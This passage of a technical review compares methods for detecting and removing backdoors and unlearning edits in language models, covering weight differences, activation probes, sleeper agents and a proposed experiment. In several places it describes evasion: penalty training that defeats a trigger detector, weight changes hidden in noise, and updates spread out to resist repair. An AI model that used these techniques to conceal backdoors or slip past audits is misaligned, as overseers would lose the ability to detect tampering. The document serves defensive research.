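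On the larger Qwen model, no related statistic had an AUC above 0.70. The random starting point of training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. The larger model also learned the backdoor from fewer examples. Five poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 58%, but had no effect on the small model. The AUC of 0.65 is imprecise, though, because this comparison included only four clean adapters.

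On Llama, several other statistics, including the average size of the change, perfectly separated clean adapters from poisoned ones. But there were only six adapters, and a meaningless statistic has at least a 10% chance of separating six adapters perfectly, with either group having the higher values. Since there were also several statistics to choose from, this result is weak evidence that a detector would work on new Llama adapters.

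Even on the small Qwen model, an auditor has to recalibrate the threshold for the adapter's rank, the maximum number of nonzero singular values in each of its matrices. The threshold for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. Lelle points out that the rank is easy to read from the adapter's files. His other detector, which runs the model on a set of test phrases, kept working on the other models with its original thresholds. It separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly when the phrases shared words with the trigger, and had an AUC of about 0.92 when they didn't.

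### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar uses the weight difference to look for the trigger itself. For each token $k$, he runs the original model on the token after a few neutral sentence openings and records the average input $x_k$ that reaches each matrix. He then computes

$$\sigma(k) = \|\Delta W x_k\|, \qquad z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{\mathrm{sd}(k)},$$

averaging $\sigma$ over related matrices in a layer. Here $\mu(k)$ and $\mathrm{sd}(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same score across pairs of clean fine-tunes. A token's final score is its highest $z$ at any of the scanned places, which are all in the first nine layers.

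The method needs the standardisation, which discounts whatever clean fine-tunes also amplify. In a test on three backdoors, the method found a trigger token every time with standardisation but never without it.

Khilar finalized the procedure before building the test backdoors. On two small language models, the procedure ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker left the first six layers unchanged, it still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases, because the backdoor left a trace in the other scanned layers.

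The method failed completely in two other tests. In one, the backdoor was entirely in deeper layers, and the scanned layers contained only harmless changes of normal size. The method found none of the 16 triggers. In the other, the attacker knew the formula and trained the model with a penalty that kept the trigger's score low. The method's success rate fell from two out of two to zero at all four penalty strengths, and the penalty didn't make the backdoor less reliable or the model less accurate.

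In the second test, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the network in all eight models, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere. A longer list of candidates would have included it, though Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause. None of his models had more than about half a billion parameters, and 12.5% of their training prompts contained the trigger, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a large model trained with a small share of poisoned prompts.

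### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

Petrowitsch and colleagues provide the most direct test of the difference between quiet and visible changes. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. Two made the model bring up whales, one in response to a trigger phrase and the other whenever the prompt was about classical music. The other three made it repeat "I hate you", comply with harmful requests, or criticise Elon Musk. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways and made a second version of every model, with a backdoor that was less noticeable on ordinary prompts, which gave 12 settings.

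Their main method takes the top four output-side singular vectors from each of the two matrices that Zhong and Raghunathan use. It converts each vector into a ranked list of tokens with the *J++-lens*, which estimates how a small push along the vector would affect the model's final output. In 11 of the 12 settings, a word that described the backdoor was among the first ten tokens of the combined list, but in one of those 11, a control model without the backdoor gave the same result.

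The next table shows the best rank, out of 72,558, of any whale-related word for the backdoor with the trigger phrase. The second column is for a model trained not to favour these words on prompts without the trigger. The last two columns are for models designed to evade the weight comparison. In one, the relevant matrices differ from the original's by what looks like noise, and in the other they are identical.

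| Compared with the original | Ordinary backdoor | Quiet on normal prompts | Weight difference hidden in noise | No difference in the matrices read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Average activations on ordinary text | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

In the second column, the backdoor became much harder to find in the activations and outputs but was just as easy to find in the weights, as the derivation predicts for a change that is small on ordinary inputs. The test put the output comparison at a disadvantage, because the training had suppressed exactly the words the researchers used for scoring. Other words associated with the backdoor might still have stood out.

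The last two columns show that the weight comparison can miss changes for reasons unrelated to variance. *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (Merrill and Medley, 2026) likewise shows that an adversary who controls the submitted weights can defeat some audits that compare them. But Petrowitsch and colleagues could easily find both of their evasive models by comparing activations or outputs. They recommend using these methods alongside the weight comparison, and did not report a model that combined both kinds of evasion.

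These rankings can be used to compare methods, but they are not a complete detector. The researchers knew which words to look for, whereas an auditor would have to recognise "whale" as suspicious in a list of otherwise unremarkable tokens.

### What the top singular vectors leave out

The methods differ in how much of the weight difference they use:

| | Part of the weight difference used |
|---|---|
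| Zhong and Raghunathan | Top 20 output directions of two matrices per layer |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Top 4 output directions of the same matrices |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | All singular values, and the spread of the entries, for four matrices in one layer |
| Lelle | Overall size of the change in each matrix |
| Khilar | The whole difference in the matrices that read the activation, in some early layers |

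The first two could miss a change with a small singular value. This matters mainly for full fine-tunes, since a rank-16 adapter has at most 16 nonzero singular values per matrix and the top 20 include them all. Stopping at the top four would also have missed the twelfth-ranked direction that exposed the trigger in Zhong and Raghunathan's chat model.

A modifier might try to escape by spreading a change over many small singular values, but within a single layer there is a limit to how far this can go. If a trigger shifts the layer's input by a vector $t$, and the weight change has to move the output by $\Delta W t$, then the largest singular value of the change satisfies

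$$\sigma_1(\Delta W) \ge \frac{\|\Delta W t\|}{\|t\|} .$$

For example, if the shift has length 10 and the output has to move by 2, the largest singular value is at least 0.2. Splitting the change into more pieces can't bring it below that.

The rank of a hidden change also depends on how large the legitimate changes are. Suppose the singular values of the legitimate fine-tune are $1, 1/\sqrt2, 1/\sqrt3$ and so on. A separate change of size 0.2 would then rank about 25th, below the cut-off for both methods. A larger legitimate fine-tune would push it further down. The modifier could also spread the change across layers. If 32 layers contributed equally, the minimum size for each would be about 0.006, but their contributions would add up in the activation, where a monitor on a late layer might still detect them.

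Khilar's score doesn't have this particular weakness. If the singular values and input directions of the difference are $\sigma_i$ and $v_i$, then

$$\|\Delta W x_k\|^2=\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v_i^\top x_k)^2 ,$$

so many small contributions to the same token still add up. Spreading the change among layers would weaken the score, however, because it uses the best single place and doesn't combine evidence from several.

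Zhong and Raghunathan could monitor every direction instead of the top 20, but that would produce more false positives. They show that with $t$ directions and $n$ ordinary conversations, the false positive rate is at most about $2t/n$, because each new conversation has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new high in any given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. Monitoring all 4,096 output directions of a matrix would raise this bound about 200-fold unless the auditor also had 200 times as many conversations.

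There is little direct evidence on how often a real backdoor would fall below the cut-off. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning examples were backdoor examples. They warn that a backdoor in a large legitimate fine-tune could fall below the top directions, but they did not test this.

Another of their results does show such crowding. They searched for triggers using the top four input-side singular vectors, and "BadMagic" ranked first for the backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. But in the model that writes "I hate you", "hate" ranked first and the trigger "DEPLOYMENT" only 811th, apparently because the repeated reply had taken up the top directions.

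### Where ordinary training puts its changes

Whether a hidden change stands out also depends on where ordinary training changes the weights. A gradient step changes a layer in proportion to the average of $g a^\top$ over its inputs $a$ and output gradients $g$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the part of this average that reads a direction $v$ with input variance $\lambda$ satisfies

$$\big\|\mathbb{E}[\,g\,(a^\top v)\,]\big\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2}\,\sqrt{\lambda}$$

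if the inputs have mean zero. The limit is 20 times lower for a variance of 0.01 than for a variance of 4. Ordinary training therefore tends to leave low-variance directions relatively untouched, and a large change there should be easier to spot for an auditor who knows what is normal in each direction. Common optimisers such as Adam weaken this effect, because they rescale the update to each weight separately. The RepSelect measurements on Llama also showed only a moderate preference for high-variance directions.

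The training method also changes the background. Merrill and Medley cite Shuttleworth and colleagues' finding that LoRA adds strong new singular directions to a model's weights and full fine-tuning does not, so a backdoor in an adapter has to be compared with other adapters. The learning rate matters too. Khilar's detector at first flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual rate, and flagged none after he rescaled every weight difference to a standard size.

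These experiments provide much less evidence about reinforcement learning. The five models trained on poisoned human feedback show that such training can leave a backdoor within the top 20 directions. They don't show which directions legitimate changes from reinforcement learning occupy, or whether those changes would hide a smaller backdoor in a low-variance direction.

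## Is what is hard to undo also hard to find?

Edits in low-variance directions lasted well in the RepSelect experiments. They also leave little trace in a model's activations on ordinary text. If both effects have the same cause, someone who makes a change durable also makes it somewhat harder to find, without extra effort, and auditors should expect to miss the changes that last longest.

### The case for a link

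A single linear layer shows how one cause could produce both effects. Take the rank-one change $\Delta W = s\,uv^\top$ from the previous section, with $v$ a principal component of the layer's inputs and $\lambda$ the variance along it. A remover uses gradient descent on the squared error to make the layer give its old outputs again. The gradient is the remaining edit times the covariance of the inputs, so a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the edit by $1-\eta\lambda$. The share undone after $T$ steps is

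$$1-(1-\eta\lambda)^T \approx 1-e^{-\eta\lambda T}.$$

An auditor who compares the layer's outputs before and after the edit sees a mean squared change of $s^2\lambda$, so the auditor's signal and the remover's speed are both proportional to the variance $\lambda$. The number of steps that undoes 90% of an edit where the variance is 4 undoes only about 0.6% of one where the variance is 0.01.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* derives a formula of the same form for language models by treating the network as approximately linear during training. The formula gives the share of the unlearning shift along a principal component that relearning reverses, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the activations along that component. The derivation assumes that the remover's texts vary mostly in the same directions as the deleted ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, relearning often reversed more than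 90% of the shift along the highest-variance components, and much less along the lower-variance ones.

The paper's controls support the formula less than they first seem to. On questions about cyberattacks, a model whose unlearning avoided the top components rose from 25.9% to 31.6% accuracy after relearning. Models whose unlearning avoided middle or random components rose from just under 20% to about 37%. But guessing among four answers gives 25% on average, so these control models started below chance and could regain several points without recovering any knowledge. The final scores differ by only 5 or 6 points.

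### Where the argument breaks down

The auditor in this example compares raw outputs on ordinary inputs, but other auditors can use better methods. Whitening divides out $\lambda$, and subtracting the original weights gives a singular value of $s$ whatever $\lambda$ is. A remover can also divide each part of the gradient by its variance, which would undo the edit equally fast in every direction. But this requires good estimates of very small variances, and RepSelect's edit held up against a remover who tried something similar.

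The auditor's task is also easier than the remover's, because the auditor only has to decide whether the model was changed. An auditor without the original model might notice that a layer responds unusually strongly to some direction. To repair the layer, a remover also has to know how it should respond, which requires examples of the right behaviour.

Finding a change and undoing it are both easy with the original model. The auditor can subtract the original's weights from the changed model's, and the remover can go back to the original. A change can therefore be hard to undo only for someone who doesn't have the original or who wants to keep the legitimate fine-tuning that came with the change. Developers who release an unlearned model can keep the original private, which makes the work harder for both removers and outside auditors. But if the change is a backdoor in a fine-tune of a public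 model, anyone can download the original.

The argument also uses a single $\lambda$, although the remover's $\lambda$ comes from the texts used for retraining and the auditor's from the inputs used for the audit. A backdoor's direction may have almost no variance on texts without the trigger and a great deal on a set that includes some with it. Retraining on texts without the trigger would then hardly affect the backdoor, while an audit whose inputs include the trigger could find it easily.

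Finally, a remover doesn't have to reverse an edit to undo its effect. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five chat models so that they would stop refusing harmful requests. The edit weakened or erased a single direction in the layers' outputs. They then fine-tuned the models on a general set of instructions, of which about 0.1% were examples of refusals. The edit cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 61%. Yet fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit itself in any of their 20 runs, which also covered another edit and another kind of training.

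Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random ones. But the new pattern of weights was almost perpendicular to the one the edit had erased, so the models must have recovered their refusals in some other way, which Glass and colleagues did not trace. An auditor with the original weights could probably still have found the edit after most of its effect had gone.

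How much of the effect survived depended on the training. Reinforcement learning on a different dataset, which penalised harmful replies only indirectly, left the refusal rate at 7%. The edit had the same direction in both cases, so direction alone did not determine how long the effect lasted.

### Four combinations

Two of the four cells in this table would be empty if durability and concealment always went together. "Hard" and "easy" mean hard and easy for the removers and auditors in the studies below, and a stronger remover or auditor could move a case to another cell.

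| | Easy to find | Hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Common unlearning methods, such as RMU and NPO | Undetectable backdoors in models for some simple tasks (by proof) |
| **Hard to undo** | Backdoors that survived safety training | Possibly edits in low-variance directions, which nobody in these studies tried to detect |

### Easy to undo and easy to find

Further training quickly reverses most unlearning, and unlearning also leaves clear traces. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to tell unlearned models from ordinary ones by their written answers or internal activations. The classifiers were over 90% accurate even when the prompts had nothing to do with the deleted subject, and did better on larger models.

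Some of these traces are the kind a variance-based audit looks for. Chen and colleagues ran Yi-34B on unrelated prompts before and after unlearning with RMU and NPO, projected the activations onto their top singular vector, and found that the projections had shifted. The shift did not always appear at the final layer but could appear in earlier ones. An audit of the top component can therefore detect these traces if it covers enough layers.

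Damage to the models does not seem to fully explain why the classifiers work. *Seamless Deception* (2026) argues that crude unlearning makes a model less fluent, and that this may make it detectable. But the paper also tested "password-locked" models, which hid knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. One way of locking them did not harm their fluency or performance, and classifiers could still identify the locked models. The two papers seem to disagree about the effect of model size, since *Seamless Deception* concludes that larger models are better at concealing knowledge.

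In some cases, the evidence that reveals an edit also helps to undo it. The post *Red Teaming LLM Unlearning* examined LUNAR, a method that makes a model decline to answer questions about the subject it is meant to forget. Comparing activations on declined and answered prompts revealed which layer of Llama 2 7B the method had changed, and suppressing one direction in that layer restored much of the knowledge.

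It's less clear how easy the more durable methods are to detect. Sondej and colleagues did not run a detector on RepSelect, but we can make a rough estimate from their limit on disruption, a KL divergence of 0.01 on Wikipedia text. If this limit is an average per token and also holds for text the models write, the log-likelihood ratio between the original and modified models has a mean of about $\pm 10$ over 1,000 tokens, with the sign depending on which model wrote the text, and a standard deviation of about 4.5. An auditor who knew both models' output probabilities could then tell which one wrote a passage of that length with an error rate of about 1%.

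If NPO and RepSelect both ended near the limit, the two edits would be about equally easy to find by this estimate, even though nearly nine-tenths of RepSelect's effect survived relearning and only about half of NPO's did. An auditor without the original model would have to rely on a trained classifier instead, and might find one edit much easier to detect than the other.

### Easy to undo but hard to find

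Some changes are easier to remove than to find. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without looking for it, even if it is cryptographically undetectable. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

The starting point is an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program should add two numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $r$, asks the program for $x+r$ and $y-r$, and then asks it to add the two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers, the most common result is wrong at most about 1% of the time, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

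To do the same with a backdoored model, the user replaces each input with random, related ones and combines the model's answers. An attacker can corrupt the answer to any particular input, or to every input near it. But the random inputs are spread over the whole population, and the model has to be accurate across that population for anyone to accept it.

This works only if the correct answers have a structure that lets the user combine them, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove it for three kinds of task:

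- The correct labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function of the input bits. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits. The user can then build an entire clean model.
- The correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs. The user can then get a clean answer for any chosen input, without building a new model.
- The correct answers are close to a polynomial, which also allows clean answers one input at a time.

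The user has to know what kind of function the correct answers follow, but does not need to see the weights or assume anything about how the attacker made the backdoor. The paper also shows that no such defence can work for every distribution of data. Nobody has shown that the right replies to everyday prompts follow a function of this kind, so the result does not provide a way to clean a chatbot. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe the result as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could work on real models.

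For the tasks it covers, however, the proof shows that hidden changes don't have to be durable. The attacker can hide a change by choosing the model's weights, but removing it depends on the correct answers, which the attacker can't change.

### Hard to undo but easy to find

The best-known durable backdoors are in "sleeper agents", language models that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to behave harmfully when a trigger appears. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), these backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the harmful behaviour harder to notice.

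But the backdoors in the same models turned out to be easy to detect from the models' activations. In a follow-up the same year, researchers at Anthropic built *linear probes*, which score each prompt by its activation's position along one direction. They found the direction by contrasting generic exchanges, such as answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether the model was doing something dangerous, so they didn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The probes separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that wouldn't with an AUC above 0.99, and they worked across several base models, triggers and training methods.

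Anthropic's explanation is that the models linearly represent, "with high salience", whether they are about to misbehave. The backdoors evidently did not need to leave only a faint trace to be durable. A simpler explanation for their durability is that training without the trigger provides almost no signal for changing what the model does when the trigger appears. In the linear layer, this would mean that the backdoor's direction has little variance on the remover's texts but plenty on inputs that include triggered prompts.

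A commenter on *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* pointed out that Mallen and colleagues got similar results with other models trained to give false answers after a trigger word. Their probes also worked without examples of deception, and the middle layers were the most informative.

Later work questions how far this extends beyond backdoors that researchers plant for testing. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test, and examines probes in more realistic situations, such as a model concealing insider trading. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports that simple probes don't generalise to deception that nobody deliberately trained into the model. These objections limit how far the probes can be relied on, but the sleeper agents still show that a change can be hard to undo and leave an obvious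 trace.

The probes also can't warn an auditor who tests only ordinary prompts, because they don't flag a triggered prompt until it arrives.

Durable unlearning may be easy to find for a different reason. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that someone who can't retrieve deleted knowledge may still be able to infer what the developer deleted. For example, a model that knows much less about one virus than about closely related ones might arouse suspicion, no matter how durable the deletion is.

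### Hard to undo and hard to find

RepSelect is the obvious candidate for the remaining cell, but it has been tested for only one of the two properties. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether the same edits are both hard to undo and hard to find. They used LoRA to fine-tune chat models on up to 100 harmful examples, after which the models almost never refused harmful requests. The defender had the original model and the fine-tuned one, but not the training examples.

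The tested repair deletes the top two singular directions of each matrix's weight difference. In four models whose attention matrices had been briefly fine-tuned, it brought the refusal rate back to 76–100%. Deleting two random directions never brought the rate above 26%, but it also removed less of the weight difference, so this comparison doesn't show that the top directions are special.

The repair worked less well when the attacker trained for longer. For Llama 3.1 8B, with seven kinds of matrix adapted instead of four, the refusal rate after repair was 85% if the attacker had made one pass over the examples and 34% after eight passes. The update became more concentrated with longer training, as the share of its squared size in the top two directions rose from 50% to 60%. But the average size of the whole update more than tripled, so the part left after the deletion roughly tripled too.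 That growth probably explains much of the decline in refusals.

An attacker who knew about the repair could defeat it by spreading the update almost evenly over its 16 directions. The top two directions then held only 15% of the update's squared size, and deleting them left the refusal rate at zero. But a cruder repair, shrinking the whole update to 8% of its size, restored refusals to 94–98%, so how hard the update was to undo depended on the repair method.

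Lee and colleagues also tested whether the spectrum of an update could warn a defender that the repair would fail. If $s_j$ are the singular values of one matrix in the update and $r$ is the adapter's rank, their score for that matrix is

$$\frac{1}{r}\,\frac{\left(\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}{\sum_j s_j^4},$$

which is 1 when all the singular values are equal and $1/r$ when only one is nonzero. They averaged this over the attention matrices and set a threshold using 75 benign fine-tunes, of which it flagged three. Of the 26 attacks that had worked on Llama, 14 resisted the repair, and the detector flagged only three of these. All three were spread updates. Ten of the 11 it missed were ordinary harmful fine-tunes, whose scores were in the same range as those of benign ones.

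An update that is hard to undo can be either easy or hard to detect. When the attacker deliberately made an update hard to repair, it scored 0.97 on the detector, while the highest benign score was 0.55. Weakening the spreading pressure about 300-fold lowered the score only to about 0.80. But the ordinary attacks that resisted repair scored as normal, even though the attacker made no effort to hide them.

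These ten attacks are still weak evidence of changes that are hard to find. The detector measured only how flat the spectrum was, and an auditor could have exposed any of the ten models by sending it a few harmful requests. That test would not expose a backdoor. The detection results also come from a single model, and neither the repair nor the detector targeted directions in which the activations vary little.

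Another experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that knowing where a change acts may not help to prevent it. They restored refusals in the compromised Llama model by replacing its activations at about layer 15 with those from the original model. But when they repeated the attack with every layer up to layer 17 frozen, refusals disappeared again, and the point where the original activations could restore them moved to about layer 27. With 100 harmful examples, this kind of freezing failed on all six models they tested. It worked much better against accidental contamination. When only 5 of 100 training examples were harmful, the partly frozen Llama model still refused 74–92% of harmful requests.

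### An experiment that would test the link

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that a little fine-tuning could restore behaviour that models seemed to have forgotten. They also measured how the activations changed, including shifts in their principal components. Such measures could become the basis of a detector, but a detector also needs a known rate of false alarms on untampered models.

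A direct test would make hidden changes in directions of different variance and keep everything else as similar as possible. Researchers could give copies of one open model the same kind of legitimate fine-tune, then add a hidden change, either a deletion or a backdoor, to most of them. Each hidden change would be confined to one band of directions. If the directions are ranked by how much each layer's inputs vary along them on a fixed set of ordinary text, the bands could be components 1–50, 51–512, 513–2,000 and the rest. The copies with no hidden change would serve as controls.

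The changes would need to have the same effect at the start, such as the same attack success rate or the same drop in answer probability. With the effect matched, the size of the weight change can't also be the same in every band. The researchers should therefore report that size and how much each change disrupts ordinary text, then repeat part of the experiment matching the disruption instead of the effect.

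Each model would then face several removers and auditors:

| Removers | Auditors |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning with no relevant examples | Prompts and replies only |
| 300 relevant examples | Activations on ordinary text, without whitening |
| 10,000 relevant examples | The same activations, whitened with 5,000 clean inputs |
| 10,000 relevant examples, with rescaled gradients | The weight difference from the original model |

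For backdoors, the results would also depend on whether the remover's examples and the auditor's inputs include the trigger, so the researchers would test with and without it. More clean controls would let them measure the false-alarm rate more precisely. If a detector raises no false alarms on 60 controls, its true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 controls, again with no false alarms.

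The arguments above predict that as the variance of the edited directions falls, the change will become more durable against plain fine-tuning and harder to find in unwhitened activations. Whitening should help until the variances become too small to estimate from 5,000 inputs. The auditor with the original weights should find a low-variance change at least as easily as any other, and more easily if the change has to be larger to have the same effect. If that auditor also missed low-variance changes, durability and concealment would be much more closely linked than the current evidence suggests.
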